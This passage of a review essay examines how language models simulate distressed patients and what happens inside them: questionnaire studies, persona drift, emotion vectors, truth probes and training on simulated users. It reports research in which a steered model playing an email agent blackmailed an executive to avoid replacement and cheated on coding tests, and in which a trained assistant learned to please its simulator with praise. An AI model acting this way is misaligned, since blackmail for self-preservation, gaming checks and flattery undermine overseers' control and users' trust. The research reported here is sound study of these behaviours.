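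Some of the remaining error came from how the models put the symptoms into words. Five graduate students read 64 of the transcripts without knowing what the models had been told. When a model had been told that a patient had a symptom on "several days", the students rated the symptom as more frequent than that 75% of the time.

Real symptom profiles also make simulated patients more useful for testing. In patients with these profiles, an AI interviewer that recorded every symptom as present would judge the eight symptoms correctly 81% of the time, while the researchers' own interviewer was correct at least 96% of the time. With patients based only on a severity label, the two interviewers would score almost the same, because these patients have nearly every symptom.

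The models' success with real profiles shows that they can describe an uneven set of symptoms in a patient's voice. But they rarely work out on their own that a particular person would have some symptoms and not others. In the interviews, that information came from a real person's survey answers.

### Students who pretended to be injured

One explanation for the average-patient pattern is that the models have never suffered. *The Average Patient* includes a comparison that bears on this, using data from an earlier study of university students by Irena Boskovic and Luciano Giromini. All the students answered a questionnaire about 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress, each rated from 0 to 4. They belonged to three groups:

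- 69 had really been injured, most of them psychologically.
- 39 had not been injured but were told to pretend. In their scenario, injured students would get a deduction from their tuition fees, and "no one would ever find out" that they were not entitled to it.
- 46 had not been injured and answered honestly.

Clinical psychologists often study faked illness by asking people to pretend to be ill, but nobody had compared simulated patients with these pretenders. The researchers had the 17 models play a student who really had been injured, then compared both the models and the pretenders with injured students who had similar total scores. The pretenders answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as the injured students (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.03). The highest ratio for any model was 0.37, and most were below 0.2.

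The researchers also trained a simple program to tell each group's answers from those of injured students. It succeeded for 16 of the 17 models but did no better than guessing for the pretenders. This test is weak because few injured students had totals as high as the models', and each model's 60 answer sheets were matched with those of only 14 to 24 injured students.

Models also faked injuries differently from people. When told to fake an injury for the money, 15 of the 17 models exaggerated, as people might expect a liar to do. They scored higher in total and answered "extremely" more often than when they played a genuine patient. Students who pretended to be injured did not score higher than students who really were.

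The people who pretended to have the injury had not experienced it, but their answers were structured much more like those of injured people than any model's were. So lacking that particular experience does not by itself explain why the models fail. This counts against a simple version of the argument that nobody can portray an experience without having had it.

It does not show that experience is irrelevant. The pretenders had presumably slept badly, been frightened and gone over bad memories before, so they may have had what Cath calls silver-standard knowledge of the injury. The groups were small, and all the participants were students, at an age when few people have been ill for long.

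The pretenders may not have been good at imagining injured people. Uninjured students who answered honestly, without imitating anybody, said "not at all" 0.99 times as often as injured students with the same totals. Perhaps anyone who fills in such a form has some of the problems on it and not others, and the pretenders started from their own. The researchers therefore use the comparison to tell people from models, not to measure how well anyone imitates.

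Another of their results suggests that producing varied answers requires neither experience nor understanding. They fitted a standard statistical formula to survey answers from 2005 to 2012, then used it to generate artificial PHQ-9 answers. These varied as much as the answers of people surveyed later, and a simple classifier could not tell the two sets apart. The formula assumes that people differ mainly in a single quantity, roughly how depressed they are, so it misses some of the ways symptoms go together. Because the formula has no understanding of people, a language model that varied its simulated patients just as well would not thereby show that it understood them.

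### Possible patients, impossible populations

The prompts in *The Average Patient* specified how severe each patient's condition was. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had models estimate the severity themselves. Keough described 120 demographic groups to four inexpensive models, each group defined by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The models answered an eight-question version of the PHQ-9 according to how likely the symptoms were in each group, producing 28,800 sets of answers. This version omits the question about suicidal thoughts and has a maximum score of 24.

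Individually, these patients made sense. Under a standard diagnostic rule, someone who scores at least 10 should have low mood or loss of interest on more than half the days. Only 2.7% of the simulated patients with such scores broke this rule, compared with the roughly 10.4% that would have done so if the models had drawn each answer separately in their usual proportions. Three of the four models had evidently learned which symptoms are central to depression. The fourth, GLM-4.7, followed the rule no more often than separate draws would have.

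The simulated populations were much less realistic. In every group that Keough could check against national survey data, the simulated average was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high. About 18% of the simulated patients scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5% of real adults. These comparisons leave out transgender personas, for whom no suitable national data exist. More than half of the simulated scores fell between 5 and 9, compared with 15% of real ones. None of these 14,400 answer sheets showed severe depression, although about one in 170 real adults scores that high.

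The size of the overestimate depends on which real data the simulated scores are compared with. The survey used interviewers for most of the period, and people may admit less to an interviewer than on a form. In a more recent round, people answered privately and scored higher, which reduced the gaps by about a point but closed none of them. The largest gap, for people on low incomes, fell from 5.5 to 4.2 points when Keough compared the simulated people with real people who were also on Medicaid, the public health insurance mentioned in the prompts.

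Some differences between groups disappeared in the simulations. Black adults score 0.33 points higher than White adults in the survey, but the simulated difference was −0.13 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A health service that used these simulated patients to look for racial disparities might conclude there were none. The models gave transgender women an average of 10.1, compared with 7.4 for other women, but nobody can currently check this against national figures.

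Keough also found that when a model answered the same prompt twice, the patient fell in a different severity band about a third of the time. The totals moved by less than two points on average, but many patients were close enough to a cut-off for that to change the band. This doesn't contradict the finding that simulated patients are too alike, because small random shifts around one typical patient are not the same as differences between people. Keough's study can't show how the models' variety compares with that of real people, since the models answered repeatedly from only one description of each group.

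### Talking too much and recovering too fast

Questionnaires show which symptoms a simulated patient has, but not how the patient talks about them. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated conversations about depression with human ones, using seven models in two existing systems for simulating patients. Patient-Ψ gives the model a structured account of a patient's beliefs, thoughts and feelings, while Roleplay-doh turns experts' comments into rules for the model to follow.

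The human messages averaged 18 words, while the averages for the simulated patients ranged from 64 to 319. More than 40% of the human speakers were still going over their problems after 16 messages. The simulated patients began to move on at around the third message, and soon described new insights and more positive feelings. Between 30% and 50% of the human messages at any point were emotionally neutral, such as brief replies that kept the conversation going. The simulated patients wrote hardly any neutral messages after the start. They mentioned signs of depression in more of their messages than the humans did, but less densely, because the messages were so long.

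As with the questionnaires, larger models were not reliably better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b resembled the human speakers more closely than the larger gpt-oss-120b in both systems. The choice of system seemed to matter more, and Patient-Ψ did better than the other system with six of the seven models.

Hoang and colleagues got their human conversations from actors and from people recruited online. They had no recordings of real therapy, which are hard to obtain because of privacy. An actor may also play depression as outsiders imagine it, so these results are weaker evidence about real patients than the questionnaire studies are. They do show that the models differ from people playing or discussing depression in the same kind of conversation.

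In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), twelve trained volunteers in Singapore, who support others with mental health problems, each had a text conversation with a distressed client played by GPT-4o. Six mental health professionals then reviewed the recordings. They recognised the client's worries about school, friendship and loneliness from their own work. But most found its replies too polished, even though its messages were short, at about 28 words. One called the client "too perfect". Another, who called it "too helpful", did not believe that a distressed client would become positive and happy within 11 minutes. In one session the client even asked the volunteer how they were doing.

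These faults look like the habits of the Assistant persona. A real person in despair may ignore a question or reject every idea. This simulated client would have been more likely to say "thank you, I'll try that" than to write what the blind man wrote on the night of the refusal, when he complained about the letter in short sentences.

In eight of the 12 conversations, the volunteer rated the client as more realistic than the professional did, and in two the professional gave the higher rating. The professionals had more training, but they were also watching a recording, which leaves more attention for noticing what is odd. A volunteer who is trying to comfort a client also has less reason to question why the client is so easily comforted.

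### Why clinicians can still find them realistic

Other clinicians have rated simulated patients highly. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026), two psychology experts interviewed simulated patients based on 30 real psychiatric records. One version of each patient received the raw record and an instruction to play the part. The other received a detailed life story and a list of facts, with rules about which to volunteer and which to withhold until asked. Without knowing which version they were talking to, the experts rated the detailed one 4.50 out of 5 for authenticity and the simpler one 3.47. Their first diagnosis was correct for 29 of the 30 detailed versions and 24 of the 30 simpler ones.

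In *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (Bossio-Botero, Yadav and colleagues, 2025), five experienced clinicians interviewed four simulated patients by voice. The clinicians agreed that the dialogue was realistic in 19 of the 20 interviews. In the other interview, the clinician thought the patient talked too much for somebody so depressed. The test was small, and the system's own developers ran it.

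Such ratings are compatible with the average-patient pattern because clinicians usually judge one patient at a time. About half of real people with PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24 have all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, so a simulated patient who has all eight is believable. If the share is exactly half, the chance that ten real patients in this range would all have them is about one in 1,000. But a clinician would have to meet and compare ten simulated patients to notice that they all had the same eight symptoms, and rating forms seldom cover more than the patient just interviewed.

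The models that simulated the highly rated patients were also given more than a severity label. Bossio-Botero and colleagues gave each patient a score for every symptom on a depression scale, and Mohammadi and colleagues used real records. In *The Average Patient*, this kind of information restored much of the variation. The results of both studies therefore support the view that a model can voice a particular patient convincingly when somebody else has decided what is wrong with that patient. Mohammadi and colleagues say that their ratings do not establish that the simulations are equivalent to real patients.

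The judges' task also matters. Hoang and colleagues had 20 mental health professionals compare pairs of simulated conversations about the same patient and choose the one more like a real patient. The majority chose the simulator that was closer to the human conversations about 92% of the time. The simulators in each pair were at least four places apart in the ranking, so the differences were fairly large. Experts can evidently notice a lack of fidelity when they have another conversation to compare, but a high rating of a single conversation involves no such comparison.

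Ratings by language models are even weaker evidence. *EmoPatient* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated cancer patient whose emotions change during a conversation about a poor prognosis. The researchers measured its "emotional realism" by having GPT-5-mini score how strongly it showed shock, fear, loss of control and mixed feelings. A patient who replied "I understand. What are the treatment options?" would get the lowest score for shock, although some real patients take bad news calmly. No clinician rated the conversations, and the researchers did not compare them with conversations with real patients. Higher scores therefore show that the simulated patient became more emotional, as it was designed to, but not that it became more realistic.

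The clinicians who found Bossio-Botero and colleagues' simulated patients realistic also rated the patients' depression on a scale from 0 to 60, without knowing the scores the designers had intended. Their totals differed from those scores by an average of nearly six points, mostly because they judged the symptoms to be more severe than intended.

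## What happens inside a model that plays someone in distress

In 2026, several teams examined the internal workings of models to see whether anything there corresponds to the despair the models write about. Clinicians who rate a simulated patient can't check this because they can judge only its words.

### The role-play account and its revision

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that everything a chatbot writes be described as role-play. On this account, the blind claimant is in despair only as a character, like Hamlet, and the model that generates him has no feelings. They write that there is "no-one at home", meaning no conscious entity with aims of its own.

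They think the comparison with an actor is slightly misleading, because an actor studies a part in advance and a model makes it up as it goes along. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model may choose no object at all and simply give answers that fit its earlier ones, so if the user has it redo its final answer, it may name something different. The claimant's persona prompt likewise mentions that he ignores his sister's calls, but not why. Asked about it, he might reply that she talked him into claiming. If the model generated the reply again, he might complain that she keeps offering him money. A real man's reason would have been affecting him all along, but the model may have invented this one only when somebody asked. (A model that keeps private notes could settle on a reason earlier.)

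Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had only been pre-trained, and they were unsure how far their account would apply after further training. They also assumed, without testing it, that there was no conscious subject behind the role-play.

Marks and colleagues keep the theatrical comparison but treat the Assistant as one more character, which post-training selects and refines. So when a commercial chatbot plays the claimant, the model might write the claimant instead of the Assistant, or it might write an Assistant who is playing the claimant. The second possibility could explain why some simulated clients are so polite.

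An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect words the model writes for other people. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user proposed to toss a coin. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The text stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave both results about equal probability across 50 versions of the test. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles how much there is to the model beyond the characters it plays, but a completely neutral simulator would not be expected to favour heads.

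### How researchers find an emotion in a model

As a model processes text, it turns each word or word fragment into long lists of numbers called activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used four steps to look for patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that correspond to emotions.

1. They listed 171 emotion words, including "desperate", "humiliated" and "weary".
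2. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word or its direct synonyms.
3. They recorded the model's activations as it read the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions.
4. They removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

The result for each emotion is a vector, a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers can then measure how strongly any other text activates it.

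In one check, a user said they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wanted more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active. The rest of the message was the same and the user was still cheerful, so the vector was evidently responding to what the dose meant.

The vectors also have a structure like that of human emotions. The main difference among them correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated this part of the work on two small models from other developers and found correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. The correlation with ratings of how intense or agitated each emotion is was weaker in these models, at 0.45 or less compared with 0.66 in Claude, and depended on which model had written the stories.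 Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the structure surprising, since much simpler programs that only compare words might show something similar.

These results are more relevant to the blind man's case than the earlier evidence about the Golden Gate Bridge. If a model represents humiliation the same way across many stories that never name it, the model has some grasp of the concept. Nobody has tested whether that representation becomes active when an official counts a blind man's cooking against him.

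### Testing whether the representation affects behaviour

Researchers can change the representation, as they did with the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and see what the model does. In this method, called steering, they add a vector to the model's activations, or subtract one, while it writes.

In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an AI that handles a company's email. Alex learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials without steering, 72% when Sofroniew and colleagues added a small amount of the "desperate" vector, and 0% when they subtracted the same amount. In another test, the model had to write code for tasks whose checks it could not pass honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% when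 they added it.

In one of the steered cheating attempts, nothing in the model's writing sounded desperate, so the tone of a simulated person's messages doesn't reliably show which emotions the model is representing.

Steering towards warmth also had drawbacks. A user wrote that his paintings predicted disasters and that he was frightened. Without steering, the model politely questioned his claim. With the "loving" vector added, it called his ability "a profound gift". A reply to the blind man could likewise become warmer but less useful.

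### Whose emotion the model represents

When the blind man writes to an assistant, the model has to keep his despair separate from the assistant's calm. Sofroniew and colleagues studied this with invented dialogues in which a human and an AI felt different things. For each emotion, they calculated separate vectors for the human's feelings and the AI's, during both the human's turns and the AI's.

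The vectors for the speaker's emotions were very similar whether the speaker was the human or the AI. They were nearly at right angles to the vectors for the listener's emotions, so the two sets had almost nothing in common. Replacing the human and the AI with two unnamed people gave much the same result. The model therefore represents the speaker's emotions separately from the listener's, but the researchers found no separate representations for the user, a fictional character and the Assistant. They accept that they may have missed one specific to the Assistant.

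They also wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as one from a user who was unworried about weeks of chest pain. Emotional activity at the end of the user's message correlated only weakly with activity just before the reply began (0.11). The activity just before the reply predicted the reply itself well (0.87), and better than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59). By that point, the activity seems to reflect the tone of the model's answer more than the user's feelings.

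A model represents emotions in much the same way when it reads a real man's message as when it writes a simulated man's, so playing a man in despair does not seem to give it a special inner view of despair. Any benefit from role-play is more likely to come from getting the model to use knowledge it would otherwise neglect.

The results also weaken a worry that follows from the virtual mind reply to Searle, that the assistant might not have access to a character's understanding. At least for emotions, the model uses the same representations for the assistant as for the other characters it plays.

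The model's representation of despair also tends to be briefer than a person's despair. Somebody who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas the emotion vectors mostly follow whatever feeling is relevant to the next few words. The researchers trained a program to detect a character's underlying emotion even when the character was talking about something else. It was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the scenario, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents the program responded most to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers did not accept its results as evidence of a lasting emotional state. The model can still infer the man's despair again from the earlier conversation.

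### Voicing a belief without adopting it

Despair usually involves beliefs, such as the belief that an appeal would be pointless. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether a model that voices a character's beliefs also comes to represent them as true. In the main experiments, the model Llama 3.3 70B played 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. All of them would have accepted claims that we now know are false.

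The researchers trained a truth probe, a simple program that learns from a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. With a persona prompt, the model gave the right identity every time it was asked who it was, but its internal representation of what was true hardly changed. Even training the model on 300 answers in character moved the probe's score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When challenged on these beliefs, the trained model defended them 14% of the time, and it often gave them up while still speaking as the character.

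A model could similarly write "no point appealing, they never change their minds" while representing it as true that some appeals succeed. This would be useful in an adviser, but it would portray despair poorly, because hopeless people don't usually stop feeling hopeless the first time somebody questions it. This may be one reason simulated clients cheer up so quickly. The evidence is indirect, because Darwin's views on physics are very different from a man's beliefs about his own future. The researchers also acknowledge that the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds.

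### Knowledge of distress, functional distress and felt distress

These findings fit at least three accounts of what the model has when it writes the claimant.

The most cautious account is that the model has knowledge about distress. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, compares this to an actor who keeps track of an injured character's pain without being in pain. The evidence supports this account well. The vectors respond to meaning, distinguish one speaker from the other, and help determine what the model writes.

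A stronger claim is that the model has functional distress, a state that does in the model what distress does in a person, whether or not the model feels it. Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude exhibits "functional emotions", meaning that its representations of an emotion make it express itself and behave as a person with that emotion might. The blackmail experiment supports this.

Williams sets a higher standard, under which unpleasant states must motivate whoever has them to stop or avoid something, and pleasant ones must motivate them to continue. Williams finds that the vectors meet the more basic conditions, since they distinguish good from bad, vary in strength and become active without anyone asking the model how it feels. But there is little evidence that they motivate a model in this way. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, and the researchers never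 steered directly along the line from unpleasant to pleasant. The model may also have written what it predicted a desperate character would do, in which case what it had learned about desperation would explain the blackmail.

Williams also assesses a study in which Ren and colleagues asked 56 models which of two experiences had made them happier. The answers were fairly consistent, but many of the experiences were transcripts that the researchers had inserted into a model's context as if it had taken part in them. A model could answer consistently by judging how such a conversation would make somebody feel.

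The third possibility is that the model feels distress. These experiments cannot show whether it does, because the same vectors could have the same effects with or without feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues leave the question open, and Shanahan and colleagues' remark that nobody is at home goes beyond the evidence. If the model does feel something, it may not be despair, just as an actor can enjoy playing a miserable man. Even a model in real distress could portray a patient inaccurately, for example by giving them nearly every symptom of depression.

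### How long the character lasts

Simulated people tend to lose their assigned traits as a conversation goes on, which researchers call persona drift. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, measured it in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, between a simulated student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and a friend who asked about the school day. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each played the student in some of the conversations. After every four messages, the same models, without seeing the persona prompt, rated the student on 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54.

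Without help, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers also tried inserting reminders during the conversation.

| What the student model received | First score | Last score |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| A short reminder to stay in character, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| The whole persona prompt again, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Specific corrections from another model, when the score had moved too far | 26.6 | 18.9 |

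The specific corrections worked best, but another model had to keep checking which symptoms had faded and give the model playing the student instructions for restoring them. According to earlier work that Leins and colleagues cite, models can still answer direct questions in keeping with a persona even as they stop showing its traits spontaneously. So the model may retain information about how the student should behave after it has stopped writing him that way.

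The study had no real students for comparison. Someone who has already described losing their homework may not mention it again, so part of the fall could be natural. ADHD also differs from distress, although the simulated patients who began to recover around their third message suggest that despair fades too.

A simulated distressed person becomes less stable over a long conversation, and a distressed user can similarly move a model away from its Assistant persona. Lu and colleagues analysed 15,000 user messages for each model they studied. They found that the models stayed close to the Assistant when users asked practical questions, but drifted away when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, asked for writing in somebody else's voice, or pressed the models to describe what their own experience was like.

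### What remains when the role ends

Everything the simulated claimant has said stays in the text the model works from while the conversation is open. If the developer ends the role-play and asks how to help such a man, the Assistant can refer back to the burns and the letter. But the model invented the burns, so rereading about them gives it no new information about blind people.

When the conversation ends, the activations that represented the claimant's despair are gone, along with the character's supposed understanding of his own life. A developer can save the transcript and include it in a later conversation, but the model will process it like any other text. Role-play does not change the model itself, so any understanding of despair it needed to write the claimant existed before the role-play and remains afterwards.

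Developers have to train the model for anything more to last, and the effects depend on the method. Sturgeon and colleagues also used a more thorough procedure, training the model on a character's general outlook and then on the character's descriptions of itself. The model then defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time, compared with 14% after the lighter training, and the truth probe showed a larger shift, of about 0.12. Training can also change what a model treats as true in ways that nobody planned. Training a model on bad medical advice, with no character in mind, shifted false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28.

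Ordinary post-training also has lasting emotional effects. Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, measuring them just before the Assistant replied. Vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" had become more active, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. The change was similar for neutral and upsetting prompts.

The way developers frame the training text also matters. Marks and colleagues point out that a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. By the same reasoning, training a chatbot to write the claimant's messages as its own might make the Assistant more despairing. If the training text made clear that the Assistant was playing a part, the training might instead make the Assistant better at playing despairing people.

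## Whether role-play improves how real people are treated afterwards

The blind claimant can judge a model only by its replies, because he cannot see what it represents while it plays him. The practical test of role-play is therefore whether those replies improve. If playing people like him gives a model some understanding of them, it should treat real ones better afterwards, in ways they can confirm. Better replies would not prove understanding, because they could have other causes. But if role-play never led to better treatment, its defenders would have little evidence of understanding beyond convincing text.

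### Imagining readers before answering

The cheapest method needs no training and no persona prompt. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Walking in Others’ Shoes*, had models consider how various people would react to an answer before settling on it. Once the model has written a first answer, their perspective-taking prompts take it through three steps:

1. The model treats the answer as a comment about to appear in public, for example on a media platform, and lists five possible audiences from different demographic groups.
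2. It describes how each audience would feel on reading the comment, and how the comment would affect their lives.
3. It uses these descriptions to revise the answer once.

In another version of the second step, the model describes how it would feel in each reader's place. Both wordings come from instructions psychologists gave people in a 1997 experiment.

The researchers mainly tested two commercial models, including the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. To measure toxicity, they had the models continue 1,604 pieces of text that had previously drawn toxic continuations from ChatGPT. To measure bias, they had the models continue sentences about people of different genders and races, and used a program to score how favourably each group was portrayed. The table gives some of ChatGPT's results. In the first row, ChatGPT was simply told to avoid toxic or biased content.

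| What ChatGPT did after its first answer | Toxic continuations | Gap between racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.52% | 0.053 |
| Revised it to be less toxic or biased | 1.16% | 0.017 |
| Revised it using scores from a program that detects harmful language | 0.52% | 0.014 |
| Imagined readers' reactions, then revised it | 0.26% | 0.014 |
| Imagined being the readers, then revised it | 0.28% | 0.021 |

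When ChatGPT imagined its readers, toxic text fell by about 89% and the racial gap by up to 73%. When it revised its answers to be less biased without imagining readers, the racial gap fell by 68% and ended up smaller than when ChatGPT imagined being the readers. But this revision cut toxic text by only 54%.

Even for toxicity, the extra benefit may not come from the readers' points of view. Perspective-taking prompts make the model write much more about its answer than simply asking it to review the answer does, which gives it more chances to find a problem. Adding more readers hardly helped, and some results got worse with ten. If each reader had added a different insight, more readers should have helped more, although Xu and colleagues suggest the longer text may have distracted the model.

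The method also made ChatGPT more complimentary about everybody. In sentences about race, the average score for positive tone rose from 0.31 to 0.80 when ChatGPT imagined being the readers. A model that praises everyone will show smaller gaps between groups whether or not it has learned anything about them. The only human judges were three college students, who rated a sample of the texts. Nobody showed the revised answers to members of the audiences ChatGPT had imagined.

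### A second look with nobody in mind

Later work shows that a model can improve its answers without imagining a reader. For example, one short prompt in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) instructs the model to evaluate how toxic its last completion was and write a less toxic one.

In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) developed a more structured version for a different problem, that a model's bias can depend on the wording of a question. Their main test describes two people and asks about one of them without giving enough information to answer. For example, it might mention a blind applicant and a sighted one, then ask which was bad at the job, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. The small model Qwen2.5-3B had a bias score of 46 on negatively worded questions about disability and 11 on the others, with 0 meaning no leaning towards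 the stereotype.

Their method has the model reword the question with the opposite slant, write its own fairness guidelines, and then revise its first answer. Across eight fairly small models, this reduced bias on the test by an average of 93%. That figure can't be compared directly with the 73% for perspective-taking, because the models and measures differed, but it shows that revising an answer can remove much of the bias without an imagined audience. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) indicates that giving a model time to reason may also help, though only in some cases.

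Perspective-taking may therefore help mainly by making the model review its answer, which other prompts could also do. A fairer experiment would have a model write the same amount about its answer in two conditions, one focused on how particular readers would feel and the other on the wording alone.

Measuring toxicity and stereotypes is also unlikely to reveal any special benefit of taking somebody's perspective, because a model can spot an insult without considering who will read it. Suppose an assistant drafts a reply telling the blind man that he should be proud of how well he copes. A toxicity check would leave this alone. But the benefits office has just cited his coping as a reason to refuse him money, and a model that considered how he would take the compliment might remove it. Researchers could test this by showing real claimants both versions of such replies, unlabelled.

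Training can preserve some of the benefit of imagining readers. After Xu and colleagues trained ChatGPT on 800 of its own most successful revisions, its chance of producing toxic text fell by about 18%, even when it answered without imagining anybody.

### Training on a simulated user's feelings

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), developed at the Chinese technology company Tencent, uses role-play to train a model directly. It applies reinforcement learning, the score-based training described earlier, but the scores come from a simulated user instead of separate graders.

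A second model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the user. Its instructions include a persona, the background to the user's problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as getting practical advice or being listened to. It also keeps an emotion score from 0 to 100. After each reply from the assistant, it predicts how the reply would make this user feel, writes the user's private thoughts, updates the score, and then writes the user's next message.

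Suppose the simulated user has lost a benefit claim and secretly wants advice he can use, and his score stands at 50. The assistant tells him that he is not alone. DeepSeek-V3 might write that he has heard this before and lower the score to 45. If the assistant then explains how to appeal by telephone, the score might rise to 70. The conversation ends after a fixed number of exchanges, or earlier if the score falls to 0. The assistant's reward is

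r = e ÷ 100

where e is the final emotion score, so this conversation would earn 0.70.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 500 such scenarios and tested it on 100 others. Its average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time. The simulated user reached the top of the scale in 42% of conversations, up from 2%, and 9% of conversations ended below 10, down from 76%. The model also improved at casual conversation, from 37.8 to 62.1, and lost very little mathematical ability.

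The best version had to write out its thoughts about the user and its own strategy before each reply. A version trained the same way without this step scored only 61.7. This fits the idea that considering someone's position first leads to a better answer, though the step may also have helped by letting the model reason more. With a different training algorithm, the advantage was much smaller (72.0 compared with 68.3).

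### Learning to please the simulator

These results may be circular, because DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing. The assistant may have learned what pleases DeepSeek-V3 rather than what helps people. It never played a user, so whatever it learned about people's feelings came from DeepSeek-V3's judgements, including any mistaken ones. The researchers call the rewards "verifiable" because every change in the score follows from reasoning that anyone can read. But readers can check only that a lower score came with a reason, not that a real person would have felt worse.

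Wang, Ma and colleagues gave the simulated users eight kinds of hidden intention so that no single trick would please all of them. They also found that the assistant had not raised its scores merely by writing longer replies. The simulated users were not easy to please, since the untrained model failed with most of them. The researchers also cite earlier evidence that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. That correlation is a reason to trust the scores before training, but a model trained to raise them may have found replies that please the simulator without having the qualities the questionnaire measures.

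As training went on, the assistant praised users much more often and expressed more empathy, while advice remained rare. This suggests that the simulator rewarded praise and empathy. In nearly a quarter of the training scenarios, the user wanted either sincere praise or agreement that they were not at fault. Some real people want the same, and the assistant may have learned to recognise them. But an assistant trained to praise people for coping could easily offend the blind man, who mostly needs to know how to appeal.

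The researchers also built more demanding simulated users, who revealed less about their feelings and never stated their hidden intentions. The successful assistant's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 with these users. An assistant trained with them from the start did worse, scoring 66.4 with the original users and 44.7 with the demanding ones. The researchers think the demanding users gave it too little feedback to learn from. Real people in distress are often reserved, like the claimant with his short, flat messages, but developers who choose the simulated users that produce the best scores may end up with ones who are unusually open about their feelings.

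Testing the assistant with real users is the only way to find out whether the training worked, and Wang, Ma and colleagues did not do this. In a convincing trial, claimants would talk to either the original or the trained model without knowing which. Researchers would ask them afterwards whether it had helped, and check some weeks later how many had lodged an appeal. Counting appeals matters because people can feel better after a conversation that leaves their situation unchanged.

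### Testing how models treat different people

Simulated people can be useful in testing even if the model playing them understands nothing. Researchers who study hiring discrimination send employers applications from fictitious people, identical except for the name, and any difference in how employers respond is real.

Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, applied similar reasoning to questions about recovering from opioid addiction, for which stigma keeps many people from seeking help. For their system, CoRUS, they started with 10,017 posts from a Reddit forum for people trying to stop using opioids and identified three main kinds of asker: patients, caregivers (such as relatives and friends) and practitioners who treat addiction. They then described each group's typical goals, experiences and ways of writing.

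The researchers then extracted 5,107 questions from the posts and removed anything that revealed who was asking. A language model rewrote each question three times, once for each kind of asker, which gave 15,321 questions. "How to manage withdrawal symptoms?" could become a message from someone on the third day without opioids who cannot sleep and keeps vomiting, or from a parent who feels helpless watching a son go through it. Such details conveyed the asker's role, so the questions did not need a label like "I am a patient".

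The researchers put the questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the average change in the answers from those to the neutral questions, and how often the models refused to answer. For patients, the reading-ease figure is the range across models.

| Who seemed to be asking | Guidance | Emotional support | Ease of reading | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | – | – | – | 8% |
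| Patient | −15% | +15% | +27% to +43% | 15% |
| Caregiver | −23% | +19% | +24% | 9% |
| Practitioner | No clear change | −9% | −15% | 5% |

Patients and caregivers got more sympathy and less guidance than practitioners who asked the same thing. Llama-3.1-8B refused 38% of patients' questions, while GPT-4o hardly ever refused.

Somebody who is vomiting and has not slept may be better off with a short, kind answer than with a long list of medicines, so less guidance is not always worse. Kaur and colleagues measured how much guidance the answers contained but not whether it was accurate, and they did not ask patients which answers they would have preferred. A refusal is easier to judge, because the patient misses out on an answer that a practitioner would usually have received.

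The method only needs simulated messages enough like real ones for models to respond to them in the same way, even if the simulated patient has no grasp of withdrawal. GPT-4.1 judged 93% of the simulated questions to be human-like, compared with 100% of real forum posts, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements against those of people recruited online. This is evidence that the questions are plausible, but it would still be worth testing the same models on real patients' messages. Even a clichéd simulated patient can expose a fault, since a model that gives that patient less information may well do the same to a real person who resembles them. The greater risk is missing faults, because if simulated patients follow the average-patient pattern, a test may never include the unusual people whom a model treats worst.

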